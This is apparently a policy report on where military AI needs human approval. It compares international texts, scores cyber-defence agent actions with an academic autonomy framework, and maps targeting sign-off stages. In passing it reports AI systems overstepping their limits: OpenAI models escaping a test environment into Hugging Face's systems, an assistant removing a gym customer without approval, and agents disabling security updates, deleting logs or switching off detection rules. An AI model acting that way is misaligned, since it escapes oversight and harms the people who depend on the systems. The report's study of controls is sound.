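China's public statements use firmer language than those of Western governments, and they are harder to test. In 2024 China launched an initiative on the laws of war with five other countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross. In December 2026 a conference in Jordan adopted a declaration on behalf of 133 states that had joined the initiative. According to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), the declaration affirms that military use of AI must remain under human, not machine, control. Read literally, this covers cyber defence and decision support as well as weapons.

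China's earlier papers suggest that it counts a person on the loop as human control. In 2022 it told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that some such weapons were unacceptable. The features that made them so included that no person could intervene while the weapon carried out its task, or stop it once it had started. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous so long as people could suspend them at any time. A Chinese officer who speaks of "human control" to an American counterpart therefore may not mean approval of each attack.

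The chair's statement from a July 2026 international conference in Shanghai, published by Xinhua as *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026), is more specific about AI agents in general. It calls for agents to have clear decision-making authority, limits on their behaviour and a traceable record of what they do. That is a reasonable outline of pre-authorised limits, but the statement covers civilian AI and doesn't bind the Chinese armed forces.

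Outsiders can't easily find out what those forces do in practice. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a commentary mostly about American policy, each major power has only a limited view of how far its competitors keep people involved.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding. It names decision-support and intelligence systems as well as weapons, and its general wording also covers cyber tools. Endorsing states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train the people who use or approve these systems to reduce automation bias, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration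 assumes that someone approves the use of a system, but doesn't require anyone to approve what the system then does.

The first version, from February 2023, called for human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the final version, from November 2023, left that passage out. The word "informing" would have covered decision support, such as software that assesses whether a missile attack is under way.

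REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The first, in The Hague, produced a Call to Action, which both the United States and China joined. The 2024 Seoul summit produced a Blueprint for Action, which calls for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI and restores the passage on nuclear weapons. About sixty states supported it, but China did not. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced an outcome that affirmed human responsibility and clear chains of command. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States and China did not endorse it.

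Support for these texts has therefore shrunk as they have become more detailed, which is a poor sign for agreement at the next summit on approval of individual actions. The texts can still have practical force through national policy. Australia's department says its 2026 settings implement the first two REAIM texts and the Political Declaration, and those settings bind Australian defence staff.

### The United Nations and the Red Cross

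The UN handles autonomous weapons separately from other military AI, and the better-known weapons talks leave out the part that matters for cyber defence. In those talks, a group of government experts has been working on a draft text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Bode (2026), speaking at a UN meeting in Geneva, noted that the draft contains specific measures to implement human judgment and control. In September a forum of ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding instrument to begin at the convention's November review conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Because such an instrument would cover only weapons, it wouldn't apply to an agent that disables accounts.

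The General Assembly opened the other discussion in December 2024 with resolution 79/239. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life, and it asks the Secretary-General for a report focused on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", which could include decision support and cyber defence. It does not require human approval of any action, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations in any case.

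A follow-up resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats them as a new forum for international norms, though they were not negotiations. At the exchanges, Bode warned that human control over decision-support systems can become nominal even when a person has the final say over each target. Bode's remedies include letting users check the system's output against other intelligence and giving them a way to report problems to its developers.

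The Red Cross committee goes further than the governments on decision support. It can't make law, but states have given it a formal role in promoting the law of armed conflict, and military lawyers take its views seriously. It holds that these systems may help people make decisions but must not replace them, and that a person has to make any judgment the law requires, such as whether a building is a military objective or whether expected civilian harm would be excessive. It also recommends that users have the time and means to check an output against other information before they act on it.

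This is more useful to a drafter than "appropriate human involvement" because it identifies the decisions that people have to make. It gives less guidance for cyber defence. Disabling a colleague's account is not an attack under the law of armed conflict, so the legal judgments that the committee wants to protect mostly don't arise.

### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a military system also serves the civilian police, the Act covers that use. Article 14 is still worth reading for military drafters because it contains an approval requirement precise enough to check.

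The rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face in a crowd to a name. The organisation using it may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

An auditor could test compliance in an afternoon by taking fifty matches that led to action, checking whether two different people confirmed each match before the action, and reviewing both people's training records. This test would not work for a requirement of "context-appropriate human involvement".

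The rule doesn't specify what evidence the two people must examine, so both could look at the same blurred image with the same high score beside it. It also allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match probably does the most harm, if EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate.

The table compares the texts.

| Text | Human involvement | Does it bind? | Cyber defence and decision support |
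|---|---|---|---|
| UK, JSP 936 | Context-appropriate involvement that achieves meaningful human control | Ministry staff | Decision support by name; cyber defence by general wording |
| NATO principles | Judgment and care, clear human responsibility, ability to deactivate | Political commitment | Both, by general wording |
| Australia, 2026 policy | An Accountable Officer and an appropriate control model | Defence staff, but not the Australian Signals Directorate | Both |
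| China's statements | Human control; for weapons, the ability to suspend them | No | Both, if read literally |
| Political Declaration | Senior oversight, trained users, ability to deactivate | No | Decision support by name; cyber defence by general wording |
| REAIM texts | Appropriate human involvement and responsibility | No | Both, by general wording |
| UN resolution 79/239 | No specific rule | No | Both, as subjects for discussion |
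| Red Cross committee | People make the judgments that the law requires | No, but influential | Decision support; little on network defence |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Two people separately confirm each biometric match | Yes, for civilian uses | Excludes purely military systems |

### One system, three sets of rules

Suppose American, British and Australian officers in a multinational headquarters all use American software that ranks buildings by how likely they are to hold ammunition. This arrangement is plausible. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes Britain's reliance on American technology and a new partnership with the United States, announced in September, to make the two countries' military AI work together better. The software ranks a warehouse first, and Australian aircraft would carry out the strike.

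The headquarters' lawyers would learn little from comparing "appropriate levels of human judgment" with "meaningful human control", and would waste weeks if they tried to negotiate a common phrase. The Cove article calls the American, British and NATO formulas "siblings", based on the same law of armed conflict. None of the three settles whether someone must approve the warehouse before it enters a strike plan. The American formula may not even apply, since Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover software in a planning cell.

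The first important difference between the allies' rules arises before anyone logs in. Under JSP 936, the British Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, and this includes a statement of ethics assurance. The Australian Accountable Officer has to document the software's limits and accept its risks. If the American supplier won't release its test results, neither officer can carry out these duties properly, and British staff may have to stay off the system. The headquarters should ask for the results months before it deploys.

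Differences in labelling rules can also mislead commanders. A British analyst who copies the warehouse entry into a daily brief would have to mark the brief as partly AI-made, but an American analyst may have no such duty. A British commander who reads the American's unmarked brief could mistake the software's ranking for a colleague's judgment, and then treat the software as a second source that agrees. Requiring everyone in the headquarters to label such products would take almost no effort.

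The countries may also disagree about when to stop using a system. British policy requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it out of use until it has been reviewed at the right level. American officers might judge the same fault tolerable and keep using the system. The headquarters would then have one group working from the list and another without it, so it needs a plan for producing targets by hand.

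The most serious difference is that the Australian commander answers for a check that somebody else designed. According to the Cove article, Australian commanders in a coalition work, in practice, to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. If the software lets one officer add a building to a strike plan with one click, that becomes the Australian procedure too. Yet Australian policy holds Australian officials accountable, and they can't transfer that accountability to a machine. Coalitions commonly give each country's representative a real power to refuse missions for its own forces, but the representative uses it at the end, after several staffs have already treated the warehouse as a target.

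It would be better to put a common check at the point where someone adopts the software's output. The headquarters could borrow the form of the EU rule and repair its weakness about evidence:

> No officer may enter a building from the ranked list into a strike plan until two trained officers, working separately, have each confirmed its military use from a source other than the software. The log must show each officer's name, source and time of confirmation.

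This rule is compatible with all three countries' policies, because none of them prevents a headquarters from requiring more. It does not replace the legal review or the commander's decision to strike. If the software nominates forty buildings a day and each of the two confirmations takes fifteen minutes per building, officers will spend twenty hours a day on them in total. A headquarters that doesn't have that much time will have to consider fewer buildings.

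## Deciding which cyber actions need approval

The public rules rarely specify which cyber actions need approval, so a unit that deploys a cyber defence agent has to write its own list. It can start from official security guidance and use the method in a 2026 academic proposal. Both need changes for military use, because a mistaken disconnection can spoil an operation that the network's defenders don't know about.

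### What official guidance reserves for people

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The guidance recommends that agents get human approval before any high-impact action. It lists resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples of actions where an error would have serious consequences. It also recommends quarantining any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it.

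One scenario in the guidance shows why logs get their own rule. An organisation gives an agent permission to write to any file on its computers so that the agent can install updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and so erases the evidence of whatever the insider did.

The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the AI agent must not make this decision, because it could label a system reset as routine and proceed without asking. They advise sorting actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Agreement among several agents is enough for moderate-stakes actions, but high-stakes actions also need a person's approval. The guidance sets no thresholds, so two units could follow it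 faithfully and still require approval for different actions.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* goes further and recommends approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". For recovery from an attack, it also recommends approval for destructive or irreversible changes, such as restoring a system or rolling back data. Taken literally, "state-changing" covers nearly everything a cyber defence agent does, including blocking one internet address for ten minutes. But the Directorate also accepts autonomous actions that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and expects AI to run several response plans simultaneously and at machine speed. The sensible reading is that a person approves every change except those that meet all three conditions.

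In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate commented on a test in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The directorate recommended approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions" (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). These include actions that expose secret information without damaging anything.

All of this is advice, and the longer papers carry disclaimers that their content is general and that nobody should rely on it in a particular emergency. A force that gives an agent power over its servers has already departed from the Five Eyes guidance, which recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

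American military units have a lot of freedom to decide which cyber actions need approval. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance within existing policy, although an authorising official must still approve every system before it operates. That official could require human approval of certain actions as a condition of operating. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, could set a wider requirement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes the committee responsible for setting baseline security requirements for all national security systems and holding their owners and operators to them.

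### Ghanem's levels, criteria and rule

*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem of Keele University and the University of Liverpool, gives a more precise method. Ghanem scores each action on five criteria and uses the scores to set the action's maximum level of autonomy. The paper is a conceptual proposal for civilian software security and reports no experiment.

The criteria are:

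- **Consequence:** how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem treats this as the most important criterion.
- **Time-criticality:** how the time available for a decision compares with the time a competent person needs to review it. It is high when the available time is shorter.
- **Verifiability:** whether a check exists that is independent of the AI model taking the action.
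- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an opponent can shape the information behind the action, and whether the action touches the defences themselves, such as detection thresholds or training data.

Verifiability is the hardest to score, because a second AI model may share the blind spots of the one it checks. Ghanem measures this with a ratio:

ρ = P_esc / (P_emit × P_miss)

P_emit is the share of cases in which the first model makes an error, P_miss is the share of errors planted independently by testers that the checker misses, and P_esc is the share of cases in which the first model makes an error and the checker misses it. Suppose the first model is wrong in 10% of test cases and the checker misses 20% of planted errors. If the two fail independently, an error will get past the checker in 2% of cases. If testers find that this happens in 6% of cases, the ratio ρ is 6% divided by 2%, or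 3, and the checker misses 60% of the first model's errors. A checker counts towards verifiability only if ρ is acceptably close to 1. Tools that apply fixed rules, such as comparing a file with a known-good copy, score best.

The table combines the five levels with the rule for assigning them.

| Level | What happens | When the rule allows it |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person acts; the machine may supply information | Always |
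| L1, advisory | The machine proposes; a person decides and acts | Maximum for actions that are hard to verify and have high consequence or high exposure |
| L2, approved | The machine acts after a person approves that action | Maximum when consequence is high or reversal is hard, and there is time for an informed review |
| L3, bounded | The machine acts within pre-authorised limits; a person can veto or halt it, and audits a sample later | The action is urgent and either reversible or verifiable, or it misses only one condition for L4 |
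| L4, full | The machine acts; people find out afterwards or not at all | The action is reversible, verifiable, low in consequence and low in exposure |

People must make some decisions regardless of the scores. These include changing the system's requirements or pre-authorised limits, accepting the remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a security control, and signing off an incident.

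The accountable owner decides what counts as "high" and "low" and records the choice. This lets a unit fit the rule to its own work, but the same action may be L3 in one headquarters and L2 in another.

### Where the rule contradicts itself

The L3 row conflicts with the paper's own text. Ghanem says the defining property of an action taken without asking is that the organisation can reverse it within a tolerable time. The row also allows urgent actions that can be verified but not reversed.

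Suppose an agent manages the tablets that patrols carry. A switch inside each tablet shows when somebody has opened the case, which may mean the enemy has captured the tablet. Wiping it is then urgent, and the switch gives a reliable signal that doesn't depend on the agent. But wiping destroys the only copy of the patrol's notes. The table allows the agent to wipe the tablet at once, while the text requires it to ask first.

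The text is the safer reading. The switch shows that someone opened the case, but it doesn't show whether that was an enemy or a mechanic changing the battery. Ghanem makes the general point elsewhere in the paper that an automated check can confirm that something meets a specification, but not that the specification was right. If the action is reversible, the unit can recover from a bad specification. Ghanem's worked examples also follow the text. An agent may isolate a live server without approval only if automatic restoration exists and has been tested. Deploying an AI-written patch at L3 requires a fixed set of tests and automatic rollback.

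The safer reading delays action in real emergencies. If the enemy does have the tablet, they can read it while the agent waits for an answer. A unit can often reduce the harm from this delay by letting the agent take a reversible action instead, such as locking the tablet rather than wiping it. If there is no such substitute, the unit either accepts the possible loss or asks the accountable owner for a written exception covering that one action.

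An action can also fit more than one row. Disabling an account may be urgent and reversible, which allows L3, but also hard to verify and easy for an opponent to provoke, which limits it to L1. Ghanem doesn't say which row applies then. Since the rule sets a maximum, the lower level should apply until somebody adds an independent check that makes the action verifiable.

### What military use adds

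Wrongly isolating a server on a military network often harms a different commander, whereas a civilian company that makes this mistake mostly harms itself. Every combatant command (a large American command that runs operations) has plans that depend on sending orders and sharing data securely, according to the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), by the head of US Cyber Command. The people defending the network may not know which plans those are.

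Consequence scores therefore need information from outside the security team. A note to the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* gave the Pentagon until January 2025 to map the networks behind its critical assets, including the missions, outside dependencies and weapon systems that rely on them. If that map covers a unit's network, the unit should use it to score consequences. The scores will also need updating, because a server that matters little in a quiet month may be essential during a deployment.

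Military use also raises adversarial exposure. Sutton (2026), in *CYBERCOM Posture*, warned Congress as assistant secretary for cyber policy that China's preparations would let it disrupt military logistics and delay deployments. An opponent with that aim could take a logistics server offline by making a few suspicious connections that prompt the defender's own agent to disconnect it. Almost any alarm about an intruder rests partly on data that the intruder produced, so responses to intrusions will rarely have the low exposure that L4 requires. In practice, L4 is for work that changes nothing on the network, such as ranking alerts, and L3 is the highest level most responses can reach.

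Ghanem's framework also covers only software. Ghanem notes that physical systems would need a separate analysis of consequences, because their actions are often inherently irreversible. Military networks connect to radars, fuel pumps and weapons. Until someone has done that analysis, an agent should need approval for any action that could stop such equipment.

This does not mean that a person should approve every action. Sutton also told Congress that AI should take over cyber work in lower-risk areas so specialists can concentrate on harder tasks. Approvers who get hundreds of trivial requests a night have less time for the request about the server.

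### Technical and operational reversibility

An action is technically reversible if somebody can restore the system, and operationally reversible if they can do so before the loss affects the mission. Security teams tend to measure technical reversibility because it shows up in their own tools.

The gap can appear even in trivial cases. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and then couldn't undo the removal. Even if the gym had restored the customer's name, the class might already have been over.

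For military purposes, an action is operationally reversible if:

t_notice + t_decide + t_restore < t_need

The terms are the time until someone notices the mistake, the time to decide whether to reverse it, the time to restore the function, and the time until the mission needs that function.

Suppose the agent disables the logistics officer's account at 02:12, and the officer has to release a fuel order by 05:00. The account must be restored within 168 minutes, and restoring it takes one minute. But the officer first tries to sign in at 04:55, 163 minutes after the lockout, and the help desk then needs twenty minutes to confirm who is calling. The account is therefore down for 184 minutes. The order goes out late and the convoy leaves without its fuel, which restoring the account can't undo.

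If the agent had alerted the officer's duty desk when it disabled the account, someone could have noticed the mistake within five minutes and restored access before 02:40. Speeding up the restoration itself would not have helped. For many actions, promptly telling the affected person is the easiest way to make the action reversible, provided the message goes by a route the action hasn't cut, such as a telephone call.

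Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm, since nobody can recall files that an intruder has already copied. In Ghanem's criteria, consequence measures the harm from a wrong action and time-criticality measures how long there is to decide, but neither measures the harm from waiting. An alarm about stolen trivial files and one about a stolen war plan could get identical scores. A unit should therefore add a sixth question, which asks how bad the harm would be if the alarm is genuine and nobody acts, and whether the unit could recover from it.

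### Four actions put through the rule

The scores below use the safer reading of L3, the lower level where rows overlap, and operational reversibility.

| Action | Consequence if wrong | Reversible in time? | Urgent? | Verifiable? | Exposure | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling one user's account | Low for most users | Yes, if the user's unit hears at once | Yes | Yes, with an independent record of where the user is | High | L3 |
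| Isolating a logistics server during a deployment | High | No | Often | Yes, if firewall records confirm the traffic | High | L2 |
| Revoking a certificate that 3,000 devices use | High | No | Within hours | Yes, if someone has found the leaked key | Moderate | L2 |
| Switching off a detection rule | High | No | No | Poorly | High | Always a person |

**Disabling an account.** Whether the agent can act alone depends on the independent check. If a door record shows that the officer entered the barracks at 22:00 and nobody has left since, a sign-in from a foreign city is very probably an intruder, and the agent can disable the account. Without such a record, the rule gives L1, and the analyst has to decide and disable the account by hand. The rule is strict even for this small action because an opponent who learns how the agent behaves could fake suspicious sign-ins and lock out a whole headquarters.

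A few accounts should stay at L2 even with a good check, because their holders are about to do something that can't wait. The operations staff should keep the list of these accounts, since the security team won't know who belongs on it. The list changes with the operation, so it might include the officer releasing a fuel order tonight and someone else next week.

The harm from waiting also varies. An intruder in a clerk's account may reach little of value, while one in an administrator's account could take over the network in minutes. The case for acting immediately is therefore stronger for an administrator's account, provided a second administrator still has access.

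In a hypothetical case, a logistics server that assigns cargo to aircraft starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. The agent can isolate the server in seconds and reconnect it in two minutes, so a technical score would put the action at L3. But that night's flights leave at 04:00, and any cargo that has not been assigned a place by then will be left behind.

Suppose that isolating the server overnight would make 40 tonnes of cargo miss their flights, whether the alarm is genuine or false. If the intrusion is genuine and the server stays connected, the intruder has a one in four chance of disabling the cargo system for days and delaying 400 tonnes. If p is the probability that the intrusion is genuine, leaving the server connected delays an expected p × 0.25 × 400, or 100p, tonnes. Isolating the server therefore delays less cargo on average only if p is above 0.4.

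The agent may be able to estimate p, but the reason for asking a person is that they can know facts unavailable to the agent. For example, six of tonight's 40 tonnes might be ammunition for a unit under fire, which would raise the threshold, or the exercise the supplies were meant for might have been cancelled yesterday, which would lower it.

While it waits for an answer, the agent could take a narrower action, such as blocking the server's traffic to the unfamiliar address for thirty minutes, and leave the cargo system running. This resembles one of Ghanem's examples of an L3 action, an automatically expiring block on a source. The block may not stop a capable intruder, who could switch to another address, but it would not disrupt the flights. If the danger leaves no time for review, L2 is not available either, and under Ghanem's text, the machine could not isolate the server at all. A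 unit that finds this unacceptable should have somebody on duty who can answer within minutes.

A certificate is a digital credential that lets a device prove its identity to the network. If an opponent steals the secret key behind a certificate that 3,000 devices share, the opponent can pose as any of them. Revoking the certificate stops the impersonation but also shuts out all the genuine devices.

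Revocation is normally permanent, so recovery means installing a new certificate on every device. Because the devices used the old certificate to connect, some of them can't download its replacement. If 2,700 update themselves through another channel and 300 need a technician for twenty minutes each, recovery takes 100 hours of skilled work, and some of the 300 may be on ships.

The looser L3 row is dangerous in this case. Suppose the stolen key appears on a public website. Anyone can confirm mathematically that it is the right key, so the leak is fully verifiable, and it is plausibly urgent. The table's wording would let the agent disconnect 3,000 devices without approval. Even with a real leak, that could be a disaster if people were using the devices to coordinate a rescue.

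Waiting is also dangerous here, because the opponent can impersonate devices until somebody acts. Rather than simply approve or refuse, the approver can usually have replacement certificates installed first, starting with the most important devices, and revoke the old certificate afterwards. The agent can prepare that plan while it waits for a decision. If there is evidence that the opponent is already using the key to send false orders, the approver may have to revoke the certificate at once and accept the disconnections.

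**Switching off a detection rule** looks like the most harmless of the four actions. For example, the agent might propose turning off a rule that produces 900 false alarms a night. No user would notice, and anyone could turn it back on with a click.

Ghanem is nevertheless right to let only people disable a control. Turning a detection rule back on doesn't reveal who got in while it was off. Analysts can sometimes run the rule over stored records, but by then the intruder may have been inside for a week. An opponent can also get the rule turned off by triggering false alarms until the agent treats it as useless.

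A badly chosen goal may also lead an agent to remove a control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, an agent judged by how few alarms reach analysts could switch off detection rules.

The request is not urgent, so it can wait for the accountable owner in the morning. If the rule stays on, analysts who face 900 false alarms may miss a genuine one. The agent can reduce that risk overnight by grouping the duplicates into a single entry without turning the rule off. Ghanem allows that kind of sorting at L4.

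### Acting outside one's own networks

Suppose the logistics officer's stolen files are now on a server in another country. The agent has found a weakness in that server and could break in and delete the files. It sends the night analyst a request for approval, with good evidence and a clear explanation. The analyst still can't approve it, because their authority covers only the unit's own network.

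The server may belong to a hospital that doesn't know an intruder is using it. The host country could treat the unit's break-in as a violation of its sovereignty, or even as an attack. American intelligence officers may be watching the same server, and the deletion would alert their target. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* lists escalation, collateral damage and interference with other American operations among the risks of using AI agents this way. The scoring method also fails here, because the unit doesn't know what depends on the foreign server and can't restore it.

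In the United States, the authority for such operations starts with the president and the secretary of defense. The U.S. Code directs the secretary to conduct military cyber operations "when appropriately authorized to do so", including outside open hostilities, which implies that a separate authorisation is needed. The president may authorise the secretary to respond in foreign networks, through the commander of Cyber Command, after finding that a foreign power is waging a continuing campaign of cyberattacks on the government or critical infrastructure. In 2018, the first Trump administration delegated further authority over certain operations to the secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Public texts don't show how far down the chain of command that authority now extends, so a unit has to check its own orders.

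The U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* (2022) requires Cyber Command to direct and coordinate military operations in cyberspace. Rudd distinguishes the command's Department of War Cyber Defense Command, which runs and defends the department's own networks, from its Cyber National Mission Force, which defends the country against hostile actors. Four other headquarters, one for each of the main services, support the combatant commands. An agent that belongs to the Cyber Defense Command does not acquire the other organisations' authority just because it traces an intruder abroad.

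Seniority alone does not give an official the authority to approve an operation either. Sutton says the assistant secretary for cyber policy supervises the department's cyber policy but has no control over operational matters in the combatant commands' chain of command. That official's signature on a policy would not authorise an operation against the foreign server.

"Outside" also includes networks at home. The Department of Homeland Security leads the protection of critical infrastructure and civilian federal networks, and military cyber forces may help after a major attack only when directed to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. An agent defending a base therefore has no authority over a nearby power company's computers, even if the attack is coming through them. Cyber Command also works on the networks of partner countries, where its teams carried out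 more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions in 2025 to look for intruders. These missions depend on the partner's consent, so an agent on one should do only what the partner has agreed to.

Congress mostly learns of sensitive military cyber operations after they happen. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*, the secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of such an operation. If an AI agent acted abroad without authority, the secretary could have two days to explain an operation that nobody had ordered.

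The clearest public American rule on approving cyber operations applies to private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, sets up a programme that lets vetted firms spy on and disrupt foreign cybercriminals under federal control. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every "operations package" and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded its approval, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it.

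This is a better model for drafters than most of the military texts, because it names the approvers, requires a written decision in advance and limits what they can approve. Its weakness is that the approvers sign off on a package, which may contain many actions. Just Security points out that the memorandum doesn't exclude operations by AI agents. One approval could therefore cover thousands of steps that an agent chooses after the directors have signed. A military version should state which targets and effects the approval covers, when it expires, and which new facts require the agent to stop and ask again.

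For an agent that only defends a unit's own network, the written requirement can be much simpler:

> The agent shall not access, alter or disrupt any system outside the networks listed in its authorisation. No approval given through the agent's request screen can permit this.

The unit should also enforce this with technical controls. The agent shouldn't hold passwords or attack tools that work on other people's systems, and a firewall that the agent can't change should limit where it can connect. In July, OpenAI's models left their test environment without permission, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software. Someone outside the agent's control should therefore monitor its outgoing connections and be able to cut them.

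## Deciding where people must sign off in intelligence and targeting

A cyber defence agent requests approval just before it acts, so the point for sign-off is clear. Targeting software usually takes no action itself. Its output informs a series of human decisions, and the earlier ones determine which targets a commander can choose from when approving a strike. An approval requirement for targeting or intelligence must therefore specify which earlier decisions also need a person's signature.

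### One warehouse, from first image to strike

US doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, which staffs usually do one to four days ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during an operation. The warehouse from the multinational headquarters example can also illustrate deliberate targeting, this time by an all-American force.

The case begins with drone video of trucks arriving at a building at night. Software counts the trucks, links them to an intercepted call about a delivery, and estimates a 0.91 probability that the building holds ammunition. The main American tool for such work is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which every combatant command uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Its Target Workbench sorts and correlates intelligence, while people remain responsible for legal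 review and command authorisation, according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. Chatbots may take over some of the ranking of targets. A defence official quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) described giving a generative AI system a list of possible targets and asking it to prioritise them, taking into account where aircraft are.

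The table follows the warehouse through eight stages. The third column shows who does the task at each stage under published US doctrine, mainly the 2018 edition of the joint targeting publication and a 2016 manual on developing targets. Doctrine often assigns a task without requiring a personal signature, so a unit that wants one may have to add that requirement.

| Stage | What AI can supply | Who is responsible | What a signature attests |
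|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Suggested places to look; alerts from video and intercepts | Collection manager | The question justifies using the drone |
| Identification | Truck counts, links between reports, a probability | Intelligence analyst | The evidence supports calling this an ammunition store |
| Nomination | A ranked list and a draft target file | Staff of the nominating command | Destroying it would serve the commander's objectives |
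| Validation | Comparison with the no-strike list and targeting guidance | Joint targeting staff, after intelligence staff vet the file | The target meets the guidance and the law |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Likely blast area and number of people inside it | Trained analyst | The standard method gives this result for this weapon |
| Legal advice | Relevant rules and a draft opinion | Legal adviser, who advises and does not decide | The strike is lawful on the facts in the file |
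| Approval | A summary and a choice of weapons | Joint force commander or a delegate | The military gain justifies the expected harm |
| Assessment afterwards | Comparison of images from before and after | Intelligence and operations staff | What the weapon hit, and whether to strike again |

These signatures cover less than people tend to assume afterwards. If a caretaker's family moved into the warehouse last month, the analyst could apply the standard method correctly to an old map and estimate no civilian deaths. The lawyer could then give sound advice on that estimate, and the commander could weigh it carefully. All three would have done their jobs, but nobody would have signed to confirm that the map was current, even though the estimate depended on it.

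The 2016 manual warns that poor target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies (quoted in Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*). A unit can act on this warning with little extra work by requiring whoever validates a target to record the date of the newest evidence that does not come from the software.

### Why one approval at the end is weak

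Suppose the district has 400 large buildings. The software scores them all and displays the top 40, the staff prepare files on 12, and the commander sees the 3 that tonight's aircraft can reach. The commander can refuse all three but can't choose the building ranked forty-first, and will probably never learn that a roadblock might have stopped the ammunition without a strike. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) raises this objection to having a human make only the final decision, since algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that "unacceptably constrain human choices".

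The earlier checks also tend to fail together. If four people each catch half of the wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, one wrong target in sixteen gets past all of them. If all four rely on the same old map, they could miss the same errors and let close to half of the wrong targets through, and the commander would still see four signatures. AI can make this worse when one model's output becomes another's input. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, warns of "recursively validated data", where a system reinforces its own assumptions and spreads the error.

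The volume of targets can also make human approval less reliable. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Processing a target doesn't mean striking it, but ten minutes of independent checking for each of 5,000 targets would take 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Manson worries that commanders still make the final decision while the ability to cross-check the information behind it erodes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that commanders are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently, but may become too willing to defer to the software.

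The final approval still matters because it is the last chance to use new information, and only someone with command authority can decide that a military gain is worth the expected civilian harm. But it is a poor substitute for the checks before it, and if a requirement mentions only the final approval, whether people do those earlier checks depends on habit.

### Putting the human decision into the design

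Some writers would move the main human decision to an earlier stage. Michael Santoro, a management professor, makes the case most fully in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. They have only weak cues, such as the van's route, its timing and the driver's behaviour. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If they aren't, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a bad basis for killing people.

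Any rule for judging vans has to trade missed threats against attacks on harmless vans. Santoro wants senior people to set that balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it does not vary with whoever is on duty. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in its pattern of engagements, instead of approving each strike. Santoro answers the objection that combat is too novel for a model by arguing that a lone operator under time pressure is unlikely to do better.

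The Breaking Defense article proposes something similar for planning. It accepts that approval of every intermediate step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive, and would build the commander's intent into the software instead. (Commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation should achieve.)

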